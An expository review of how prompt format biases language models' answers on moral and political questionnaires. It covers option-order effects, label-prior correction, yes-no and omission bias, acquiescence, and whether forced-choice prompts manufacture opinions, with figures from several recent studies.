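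Researchers can sensibly present a Likert scale in only two orders, forward and reversed, because shuffling the points would make the scale confusing to read. Averaging the answers from both orders balances a bias toward either end of the list. On a five-point scale, however, the midpoint is third in both orders, so a bias toward the third position remains after averaging.

Averaging scores over the original and reversed option orders can hide a strong position bias. A model that always chose the last of six points would score 6 in one order and 1 in the other, for an average of 3.5. A model that consistently gives middling answers would get the same average, so papers need to report the orders separately.

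### Estimating and removing a label prior

Instead of running every item in several orders, a researcher can estimate how strongly a model favours each label and then correct for it. Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind in 2021, and Zheng and colleagues later developed one for multiple-choice questions. The idea is that the observed probability of label $i$ combines a label prior $b_i$, the model's general preference for that label, with its response $c_i$ to the content:

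$$P(i) = \frac{b_i\,c_i}{\sum_j b_j\,c_j}$$

Dividing each observed probability by the prior and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers the content part. In the promise example, a pull of 2 corresponds to a prior of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. When "wrong" is labeled A, its observed probability is 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for B. Dividing 0.92 by 0.88 and 0.08 by 0.12, then rescaling, gives about 0.62 for "wrong", the true value.

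One way to estimate a model's prior preference for each label is to replace the question and options with a placeholder such as "N/A" and read the label probabilities. This takes a single query, but a chat model may respond differently when the prompt contains no question. Researchers can instead run a few real items in several orders and average the log-probability of each label, so that the effect of the options' content cancels out. They can then run the remaining items in one order and apply the same correction to all.

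Both approaches assume that the prior is the same for every item. If the pull on one item were 3 and the researcher corrected for 2, the result in the promise example would be 0.82 instead of 0.62. The direction of the pull also differs between models, so each model needs its own estimate. Early work found a preference for A, and later work found one for the end of the list. The prior includes both position and label effects, which is harmless as long as the layout stays the same.

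A moral questionnaire has no answer key, so researchers can check only whether a correction makes the answers agree across option orders. A correction may not achieve even that. In *Look at the Text*, the models whose first-token and written answers disagreed most often still had first-token answers that depended more on option position after correction than their written answers did. For those models, switching to the written answers helped more than correcting the first-token probabilities.

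## Experiments that flip the question: yes, no and agreement

A researcher can reword a question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. Someone who thinks a promise should be kept ought to answer "no" to "Should she break her promise?" and "yes" to "Should she keep her promise?" If a model answers "yes" to both questions or "no" to both, its decision has changed with the wording, which is called yes-no bias.

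Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) ran this test in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave people and models dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome. The dilemmas were based on historical events and concerned matters such as tyrannicide, assisted suicide and paying a ransom. A given course of action corresponded to "yes" in one wording and "no" in the other. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no", so their decisions changed with the wording. They did the same on everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

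### A pull towards "no" and a preference for doing nothing

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act. It is easy to confuse with yes-no bias, because "no" is often the answer that favours inaction.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to give money to a charity. In one situation no payment is scheduled, and in the other a payment will go out tomorrow unless they cancel it. Two questions about each situation are enough to distinguish three kinds of respondent.

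| Situation | Question | Wants the charity to get the money | Always prefers to do nothing | Always says "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payment exists | Will you make the payment? | yes | no | no |
| No payment exists | Will you keep the money? | no | yes | no |
| Payment due tomorrow | Will you cancel the payment? | no | no | no |
| Payment due tomorrow | Will you let the payment go out? | yes | yes | no |

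The first two questions describe the same situation, so answering "no" to both shows a yes-no bias. Someone with only an omission bias answers "no" and then "yes", which is coherent. The first and third questions describe different situations, but "no" means doing nothing in both. A researcher who asked only those two could not tell a yes-no bias from an omission bias, because either one would lead to "no" both times.

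### Agreement with whatever the statement says

The best-known effect of this kind in human surveys is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. The MFQ-30 does not correct for this bias, because none of its statements is reverse-scored. If a model's agreement ratings were each half a point too high, every foundation's score would rise by 1.5 points, since each foundation has three agreement items.

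Tjuatja and colleagues looked for acquiescence with 176 survey questions and found no consistent pattern. But they reworded the questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and Braun points out that it isn't always clear what a "yes" to such a question means. He therefore gave five models about 38,000 question variations, built from nine classification tasks on legal texts. A neutral version asked whether a contract clause was valid or void. Others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

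In the seven English tasks, switching from the neutral question to a plain yes-or-no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The "disagree" question reverses the meaning of "no", so answering "no" means accepting that the clause is valid. Braun reports that "no" also became more common with this question in four of the five models, and concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. Such a bias would be neither acquiescence nor its opposite. The German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

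The counts support this conclusion less well than they first appear to. For the "disagree" question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option, such as "void", in the neutral version. But "no" here means the first option, "valid", so the comparison should be with the first option's count. The table shows the share of English answers that accepted the first option under each wording, calculated from his counts.

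| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?" (answered "yes") | "Do you disagree?" (answered "no") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

A coherent model would have the same figure in the last two columns. For the first four models, the "agree" figure is 20 to 30 points higher, so they answered "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both, as acquiescence predicts. GPT-4o was almost balanced.

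All five models also accepted the first option less often under either wording than under the neutral question. They may have been reluctant to endorse a claim that stood alone, or the neutral question may have inflated the first option's share by always listing it first. The wording clearly changed the answers, but the English results don't establish a general tendency to answer "no". Those results also come from contract clauses and similar texts, with only one prompt per wording, so they are weak evidence of the direction of the effect on moral questions.

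### What a single flip leaves mixed together

Suppose a prompt asks, "Do you approve of breaking the promise? Answer only with yes or no." A model that replies "yes" agrees with what the question proposes, uses the word "yes", and picks the option listed first. Changing "approve" to "oppose" reverses the judgement that "yes" expresses, but a "yes" still combines agreement, the word and the first position. If a model answers "no" to both questions, the flip alone can't show whether it favours the word "no", favours the option listed last, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes.

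*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates them by varying each independently. The experiment uses 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, 19 of them word for word. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered in 23 configurations of model and reasoning setting, for a total of 1.35 million trials, each a new conversation at temperature 1. Several Claude configurations refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main comparisons use at most 18 dilemmas.

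In each dilemma, one course of action follows from weighing costs and benefits and the other from a moral rule. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model chooses the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for it, and $p_-$ the probability that it chooses the same course when "no" stands for it. Huang combines them into a stance $z$ and a bias $b$:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

If $p_+ = 0.9$ and $p_- = 0.7$, the stance is 0.6 and the bias is 0.2. A model that always says "no" has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. A model that always says "yes" also has a stance of 0, but its bias is +1. A constant tendency towards either word therefore cancels out of the stance, and the bias measures the size and direction of that tendency.

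### Separating the word from its position

To separate word from position, Huang asked for "yes or no" in some prompts and "no or yes" in others. If $w$ is the pull of the word "yes" and $o$ is the pull of the option listed first, the two orders give

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = w + o, \qquad b_{\text{no first}} = w - o.$$

The word term is the average of the biases in the two orders, and the position term is half their difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a bias of −0.91 in the usual "yes or no" order, the largest among the models compared below. A model with this bias and no moral stance would choose the cost-benefit course 4.5% of the time when "yes" meant choosing it and 95.5% of the time when "no" did. The word term was −0.70 and the position term −0.21, which add up to −0.91. In the "no or yes" order, the position term changes sign, and the bias shrinks to about −0.48.

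Huang applied the same check to Cheung and colleagues' questions, pairing the original closing questions with reworded ones. Huang then subtracted the share of pairs where the model answered "yes" to both from the share where it answered "no" to both. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 0.94 when the prompt asked for "yes or no" and 0.22 when it asked for "no or yes", so most of that model's apparent preference for "no" depends on "no" coming last. The difference for Sonnet 4.5 fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.79.

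### Separating the word from the verdict

The word term still combines two effects, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang separated them by replacing the words with letters. In one prompt, the question is whether the model approves, with "A" for yes and "B" for no; another prompt swaps the letters. The two verbs (approve and oppose), two letter assignments and two printed orders give eight versions of each question. Across these versions, the affirmative verdict appears equally often with each verb, letter and position, so any preference for it that remains in the average is verdict attachment.

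| Model, reasoning off | Bias on the yes/no flip | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models have large biases on the ordinary flip and no detectable verdict attachment, although Sonnet 4.5's letter result is based on only 11 dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Luna shows the reverse, so an ordinary audit with one flipped question would have rated it the most coherent of the three. With letters, Luna gave the affirmative verdict in 71% of replies. Given its average stance, this means it approved of the cost-benefit course in about 57% of replies to "approve" questions and opposed it in about 85% of replies to "oppose" questions. In a coherent model, those two figures would add up to 100%.

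Luna's attachment doesn't depend on the letters. It was +0.38 with the digits 1 and 2 and +0.39 with plus and minus signs, and it was positive in all 15 combinations of five label sets and three reasoning settings. The attachment disappears when the answers are plain "yes" and "no", and the reason is less clear. If the components add up, a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" would have to offset it. Alternatively, the attachment may appear only when the model has to translate a verdict into an arbitrary label.

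Swapping words and positions cannot reveal verdict attachment. Models other than Luna also have it. With letters, Claude Sonnet 5 scored +0.26 without reasoning, and GPT-5.4 mini scored +0.22.

### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are opposites

This analysis assumes that "no" to approving amounts to "yes" to opposing, and vice versa. But a person may neither approve of something nor oppose it. A model with that attitude would answer "no" to both questions and get a bias of −1, even though its answers are consistent.

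Huang gives three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the Claude results. First, when the models answered in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on almost every dilemma, yet Sonnet's word term was −0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini's was close to zero. The third and strongest reason is that the pull towards "no" largely vanished when arbitrary labels replaced the words, although the verbs stayed the same. A model that neither approved nor opposed should have chosen the negative label as often as it had said "no". Luna's answers are a separate problem for this explanation, because a neutral model would not say that it both approves and opposes.

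Huang also repeated the experiment on three models with the kind of rewording that Cheung and colleagues used. This rewording changes the whole question, so that one version asks about the cost-benefit course of action and the other about the one that follows the rule. Seven of the 20 pairs came directly from the original materials. For the other 13, Huang wrote one of the two questions in the same style.

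| Model, reasoning off | Bias, "approve" and "oppose" | Bias, whole question reworded | Verdict attachment, "approve" and "oppose" | Verdict attachment, whole question reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.96 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.94 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.35 | +0.42 | +0.13 |

Luna's verdict attachment fell to a level this experiment can't distinguish from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. Its bias on the ordinary flip, which had been close to zero, grew to −0.35. So Luna looked coherent when one verb changed but clearly biased when the whole question changed. Random variation is an unlikely explanation. When Huang repeated the same prompts days later, Luna gave the same answer only 86% of the time, but its average stance moved by only 0.001.

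The +0.42 therefore depends on both Luna and the approve/oppose questions. It shows that a balanced flip can hide a large bias, but researchers couldn't correct Luna's answers to another questionnaire by subtracting it. The direction of the Claude models' bias looks more dependable, since both ways of flipping the question gave strongly negative figures.

### A reference scale without "yes" or "no"

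The stance $z$ still comes from forced answers, so Huang used rating prompts to measure each model's view without them. The model rates how acceptable a course of action is, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and then rates the alternative. If it rates the cost-benefit course 7 out of 10 and the other course 4, the difference is +0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. Other versions ask which course is right or what one should do, or reverse the scale. The average over 24 such prompts is the model's graded stance, $\theta$.

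The form of the question also affected the ratings, but less. Ratings of the same dilemma typically had a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 across versions of the question, on a scale two units long. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variance behind that spread came from the change of version and about 10% from random variation between repeated replies. At temperature 1, 40% of repeated rating questions got the same answer every time. Averaging many replies to one version would therefore give a result that looked precise but still depended on the version.

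Across dilemmas, the graded stance agreed well with the stance from the balanced yes-or-no questions, with correlations of 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.92 for Luna. Even for Sonnet 4.5, whose individual yes-or-no answers were nearly useless, Huang's average over both wordings ranked the dilemmas in a similar order to the graded stance.

The ratings also showed what looks like a real moral difference. Gemini 3 Flash favoured sacrificing someone in several dilemmas where the other models opposed it. In one, it scored +0.99, against an average of about −0.67 for the other models. Huang read around 20 of its raw replies and found that they argued for the sacrifice before giving a rating, in terms that fit a simple weighing of lives. The model also gave the matching rating when the scale was reversed and chose the same course in free text, a combination that a response bias would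 not produce.

### Why undecided answers show the bias most

A model's average bias depends partly on which dilemmas the researcher chose. As with option order, a modest pull can change the answer when the model is close to undecided, but hardly shows when it has a firm view. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's susceptibility, the amount by which the wording shifts its stance. The other parameter, $s$, controls how sharply its answers respond to its stance, and a small $s$ means that it turns even a slight preference into a near-certain answer. With $m = -0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, the same susceptibility produces very different biases:

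| Graded stance $\theta$ | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Bias $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.99 | −0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

A researcher who used only dilemmas like the last one would wrongly conclude that this model had almost no bias. A questionnaire with many uncontroversial statements could lead to the same mistake.

Three models had an average bias near zero, but the result needs a different interpretation for each. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull should have shown up. The fit put its susceptibility to the word at −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, so a modest pull remains possible. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and according to the fit, its average was flat because a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option offset each other.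 Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data barely constrain its susceptibility.

Decisiveness is different from sampling temperature, although both affect how extreme the probabilities are. Every configuration ran at temperature 1, yet the fitted $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Huang compared the printed answers with the token probabilities in two open-weight models. The answers matched a temperature of about 1, as they should, while the fitted $s$ was 0.27 to 0.30. The fitted $s$ fell by about half when the models reasoned first.

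In the only real test of the fit, Huang used Haiku's fitted values to predict its average bias on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes-or-no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49, while the predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one −0.32. Both predictions were good, but the old average would have predicted the position term better. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The curve convincingly explains why bias varies with the choice of dilemmas, but it is of little use for correcting any one answer.

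### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answered usually reduced the large biases. Sonnet 4.5's bias started at −0.91 and moved 0.70 towards zero, while Haiku 4.5's moved 0.31 and Opus 5's moved 0.28. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated one component of the bias, the position pull, which went from −0.13 to −0.02, but it didn't reliably change another, the word pull.

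The flip alone would have been a poor measure of how reasoning affected the GPT models. As the reasoning setting rose from none to low to high, Luna's bias barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. GPT-5.4 mini went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one, so a little reasoning made its answers less coherent.

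The setting also doesn't guarantee that the model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it used a median of seven. A study that compares "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" may therefore be comparing two nearly identical conditions, and readers can't tell unless it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used.

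Reasoning also created a parsing problem. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 often put its answer in bold with the full stop inside the formatting, and the main parser rejected 35% of its replies to the yes-or-no questions, though nearly all of them contained a clear "yes" or "no". The parser accepted more replies on dilemmas where the model strongly favoured one side, which are the least likely to show bias. When Huang included the recovered answers, the improvement from reasoning rose from +0.06 to +0.14. The position pull still shrank, and the word pull still showed no reliable change.

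The smaller effects in this study should be treated with caution because each figure rests on at most 18 dilemmas. Huang estimated 276 components, and the published intervals are not adjusted for that number. After a correction for multiple tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias, all except the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort. The dilemmas are also familiar and may have been in the models' training data. Huang, the sole author, also wrote the reworded questions and checked the hard free-text cases, and no other group has yet repeated the full design.

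### Omission bias when the default changes

None of this settles how much of the models' reluctance to act is a moral preference. *OMIT the Action*, a benchmark published by Lee, Song and colleagues in October 2026, addresses that question directly. It started with the 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, which GPT-5 rewrote as pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend is ready to put the deer down but waits for the driver's word, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?"

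A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second, and one that favors leaving the deer alone should do the reverse. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias that holds across framings, and "yes" both times as action bias.

They had GPT-4.1 mini answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of these roles consistently led it to favor opposite outcomes. They then tested eight models without assigning them a role.

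| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

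In all three families with two sizes, the larger model gave a double "no" less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, but it answered "yes" twice in nearly a quarter of the pairs, so its decisions still depended heavily on the framing. The first two columns also help to rule out randomness, because a model answering at random would give a double "no" and a double "yes" equally often, and seven of the eight models clearly favoured the double "no".

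The selection of scenarios raises these rates. On average, the models answered "no" twice in about 30% of the chosen pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample of all valid pairs and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. This fits Huang's finding that bias shows most when a model is undecided, if the scenarios that divided the philosophers also left the models less certain. The selection also means that the rates in the table apply to hard cases, not to moral questions in general.

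The benchmark changes what happens by default, but "no" means inaction in both versions, as in the first and third questions of the charity example. A model that always favoured the word "no" would therefore score 100% for omission bias. The prompts also list "yes" before "no", so a model that always favoured the last option would get the same score. Huang's results can't be used to correct for these preferences, because Huang tested different and mostly newer models. Adding two more questions, in which "no" meant acting, would show how much of the effect is a preference for inaction.

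The same ambiguity affects attempts to reduce the bias. Lee and colleagues found that when the model reasoned step by step or stated a general moral principle before answering, double "no" answers became less common on average, but both consistent answers and double "yes" answers became more common. Two other methods, which had the model give a tentative answer and then reconsider it, made double "no" answers more common. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a preference for inaction and then rationalises it. An early preference for the word "no" could produce the same pattern, and this explanation is plausible because reasoning first reduced the word pull in some Claude models.

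## Experiments that remove the demand to choose

Nearly every experiment described so far told the model to pick an answer. A more basic objection to moral questionnaires is that this instruction creates the opinions it is supposed to measure. The researcher records the model's choice as its view, even though the model might have set out both sides of the question and endorsed neither if it had not been told to choose.

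*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this objection on the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers, none of them neutral. A weighted sum of the answers places a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but the argument doesn't depend on those models.

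### How earlier studies got their answers

In February 2024, Röttger and colleagues found 12 articles that had given the test to a language model. Ten used a forced-choice prompt, such as "please choose one of the following." One article described its prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases", while another said only that it needed answers in the test's format. The other two let the model write freely and classified the text as agreement or disagreement. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three tested robustness by any means other than repeating the same prompt.

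According to the review, David Rozado completed the whole test for each of 24 models in a 2024 study by telling the model to answer with one of the options, repeating the question up to ten times until it did, and picking an answer at random if it never did. A model that declined nine times and then agreed therefore gets the same score as one that agreed at once. The random picks pull a model's score towards the middle of the map, so they can't explain a consistent lean, but they hide how often the model declined.

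### What the models did when nobody insisted

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models all 62 propositions at temperature 0. They listed the four options but didn't tell the model to pick one. A matching program counted a reply as valid if, for example, it mentioned exactly one option. They then added one of four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The second told the model that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would also die.

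| Model | Valid replies without forcing | Effect of the forced-choice prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with all four |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | worked best with the mildest |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 45.2% | complied until the prompt mentioned bad consequences |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.5% | complied until the prompt mentioned bad consequences |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 1.6% | at least 80.6% valid |
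| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0% | at least 80.6% valid, rising with force |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | worked best with the mildest |
| GPT-4 (both versions) | 0% | few or no valid replies |

Without forcing, the tenth model, Llama 2 70B Chat, fell between the two smaller Llama models, and it reacted to the prompts as they did. GPT-3.5, which all 12 earlier articles had tested, gave one valid reply across its two versions. Almost every answer that the forced-choice studies attributed to it was therefore probably one it would not have given by default.

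In this comparison, Röttger and colleagues counted only how many replies were valid, so the results show that the instruction determines how much of the test a model completes. They also say that answers change depending on how a researcher forces them, but this comparison doesn't show that a model which agrees under one instruction disagrees under another.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the invalid replies, spread evenly over the ten models. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically with a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." The model argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only six. Invalid replies are therefore not always neutral. At least 17 of the 22 one-sided replies must also have contained the disclaimer, since only five of the 100 lacked it.

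### Rewording the question and asking for an essay

Only Mistral 7B v0.1 and the later GPT-3.5 gave enough valid replies for a further test of wording. Röttger and colleagues used the prompt that mentioned losing a job and changed only the opening question, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view" in "What is your opinion on the following proposition." Across ten versions, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the question used the word "thoughts", but disagreed when it used "view".

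The final scores also changed. Mistral's position on the economic and social scales was (−3.6, −5.2) when the prompt asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when it asked how the model "perceived" the propositions. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Each shift was about three points on the map, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 map. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording.

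The researchers then removed the options and had the same two models write about each proposition in ten settings, such as a blog post, a newspaper commentary or a podcast. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

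Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so a one-way shift suggests that the multiple-choice format made agreement more likely, the essay format made disagreement more likely, or both. Of the 200 texts that people labelled, 158 disagreed with the proposition and 32 agreed. Röttger and colleagues mention a general tendency to disagree as a possible reason why the written answers looked slightly more stable. With open-ended prompts, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13.

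The tendency to disagree more often could also explain why the written answers looked more right-wing and more libertarian. On the economic scale, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right. On the social scale, 84.6% and 69.2%, respectively, went from authoritarian to libertarian. The political direction of a switch from agreeing to disagreeing depends on how the test worded the proposition. Disagreeing that children must above all learn discipline counts as libertarian, and disagreeing that corporations need environmental regulation counts as right-wing.

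The essay experiment also demanded a choice. Every prompt told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so the experiment compared one forced format with another. Only the multiple-choice prompt included a threat to the user's job, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the format. None of the experiments had the models discuss a proposition without a list of options or an instruction to take a side, which is how a user would most likely raise one.

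### Whether the prompt manufactures the opinion

These experiments support an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Without a demand to choose, the model takes no side.
2. The forced-choice prompt makes it take one.
3. So the side it takes is not evidence of a view it already held.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a researcher has to force a model to pick a side, drawing conclusions about the model from its choice seems unjustified.

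The first premise holds much better for some models than for others. By the study's definition, GPT-4 took no side on any proposition, but Mistral 7B v0.1 picked an option for about three-quarters of them without being forced, so the argument covers only the remaining quarter for Mistral.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that the demand to choose determines which side the model takes. The instruction "You have to pick one of the four options" is the same for every proposition, so it can explain why the model answers at all, but not why it agrees with one proposition and disagrees with another. Which side it takes has to depend on its response to the content, or on the order, labels and wording of the prompt. Forced answers are therefore evidence of a leaning to the extent that researchers can rule out effects of order, labels and wording, and the earlier experiments show that they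 often can't.

Suppose a model discusses both sides in 96% of its replies to an item, disagrees in 3% and agrees in 1%. Under a forced-choice prompt, it might disagree 75% of the time, which would preserve the three-to-one ratio. That figure would be informative about the rare replies in which the model takes a side, but misleading about how it usually responds. Strictly restricting generation to a one-token answer preserves the ratio by construction, but an instruction to choose is new text that can affect both answers and so change the ratio.

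A common reply to the manufactured-opinion argument is that declining to answer is itself trained behaviour. A model that says it has no personal opinions is probably repeating a policy its developer taught it, so the disclaimer doesn't show that it has no leaning. Röttger and colleagues partly agree, noting that training on human preferences gives a model default positions, which makes it meaningful to try to measure them.

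More recent evidence confirms that whether a model declines to answer can depend on things that have little to do with a moral view. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of 480 rating questions about the two vet dilemmas with reasoning off or at low effort. It refused none when given a budget for reasoning, even though it barely used that budget. The model also began to refuse these dilemmas between one round of data collection and the next, although its name had not changed. Such refusals may come from the company's safety filters as well as from the model. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning never refused in more than 100,000 replies to Huang's fixed-answer prompts. Those prompts concerned moral dilemmas, so the contrast with GPT-4's reaction to political propositions is only suggestive.

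However, this reply also weakens the case for forced answers. If training produced the disclaimer, it probably also shaped the side the model takes when forced to choose, and neither is more clearly the model's real position. The disclaimer is more useful for learning what a chatbot tells users about abortion, since it usually declines to take a side, and the forced answer is more useful for predicting what a model will do when it has to approve or reject content.

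A forced answer may still reveal a stable leaning, and the paraphrase test gives some support for this. Mistral never contradicted itself across paraphrases on 48 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 never did on 39. But a model can easily be stable without having a leaning, since one that disagreed with everything would have passed the test on every proposition.

Repeating one prompt is an even weaker test. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum. Each model had to decide whether the behaviour was acceptable and give its reasons, and it judged each dilemma as many times as people had. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, roughly the difference between a 50–50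 split and an 84–16 split. Even the models closest to human opinion often gave the same verdict nearly every time. A forced verdict can therefore be highly repeatable even on the questions where an even-handed reply would seem most natural.

A better test would check whether the forced answer predicts how the model responds when it doesn't have to choose. For example, a researcher could take the 22 one-sided replies that Röttger and colleagues found and compare the side each one supports with the option the model picked when forced. Agreement would be good evidence that the forcing prompt revealed an existing leaning.

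Defenders of the fixed format also point out that different political tests tend to give the same result. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for using the Political Compass Test, citing Rozado's 2024 study as finding that models lean in a consistent direction across diverse tests. The format was also practical, because the study collected more than 260 million answers and generating essays instead would have been too expensive.

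Bernardelle and colleagues' own results fit the claim about direction. They had seven open-weight models take the test as 200,000 invented characters, and each model's answers fell mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant. Exact positions were less reliable. For Llama 3.1 70B, reordering the options moved the average position by 0.10 on the economic scale and 0.05 on the social scale, but rephrasing the prompt moved it by 0.40 and 0.54. Even so, the differences between models in how widely their answers spread largely persisted after the rephrasing.

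Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when all of them force an answer, because they may share the same distortion. Comparing different formats is more informative, and Röttger and colleagues' review lists studies that allow this. A forced-choice study placed a version of GPT-3.5 at about (−5, −5), which is left-wing and libertarian. Another study let the same version write freely, classified the text, and placed it at about (0, −4), which is still libertarian but no longer left-wing. A third study, which used free text and a Bangla translation, placed it at (2, 3), which is right-wing and authoritarian. The comparison is rough because the studies also differed in other ways, but it suggests that agreement on direction can support a claim about one scale in one language without supporting the full profile.

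### Making a model decide in its own words

A forced-choice prompt requires the model to pick a side and to answer in a fixed format, such as a letter, a number or "yes". Researchers can drop either requirement and keep the other.

| | Fixed answer code | The model's own words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must take a side | multiple choice with a forced-choice prompt | the essays of Röttger and colleagues, the free-text decisions of Huang |
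| Need not take a side | multiple choice without a forced-choice prompt | ordinary conversation |

Huang, whose crossed design separated the effects of word, position and verdict, also ran an experiment in which the model still had to choose but no longer answered with a code. The prompt described a dilemma and its two courses of action. One of the 12 wordings then continued, "You must decide. What would you do?" and told the model to name a single course of action in its own words, without a letter or "yes" or "no". A separate judge model read each reply and recorded which course it chose, or that it made no clear commitment. The judge did not have to assess whether the decision was right.

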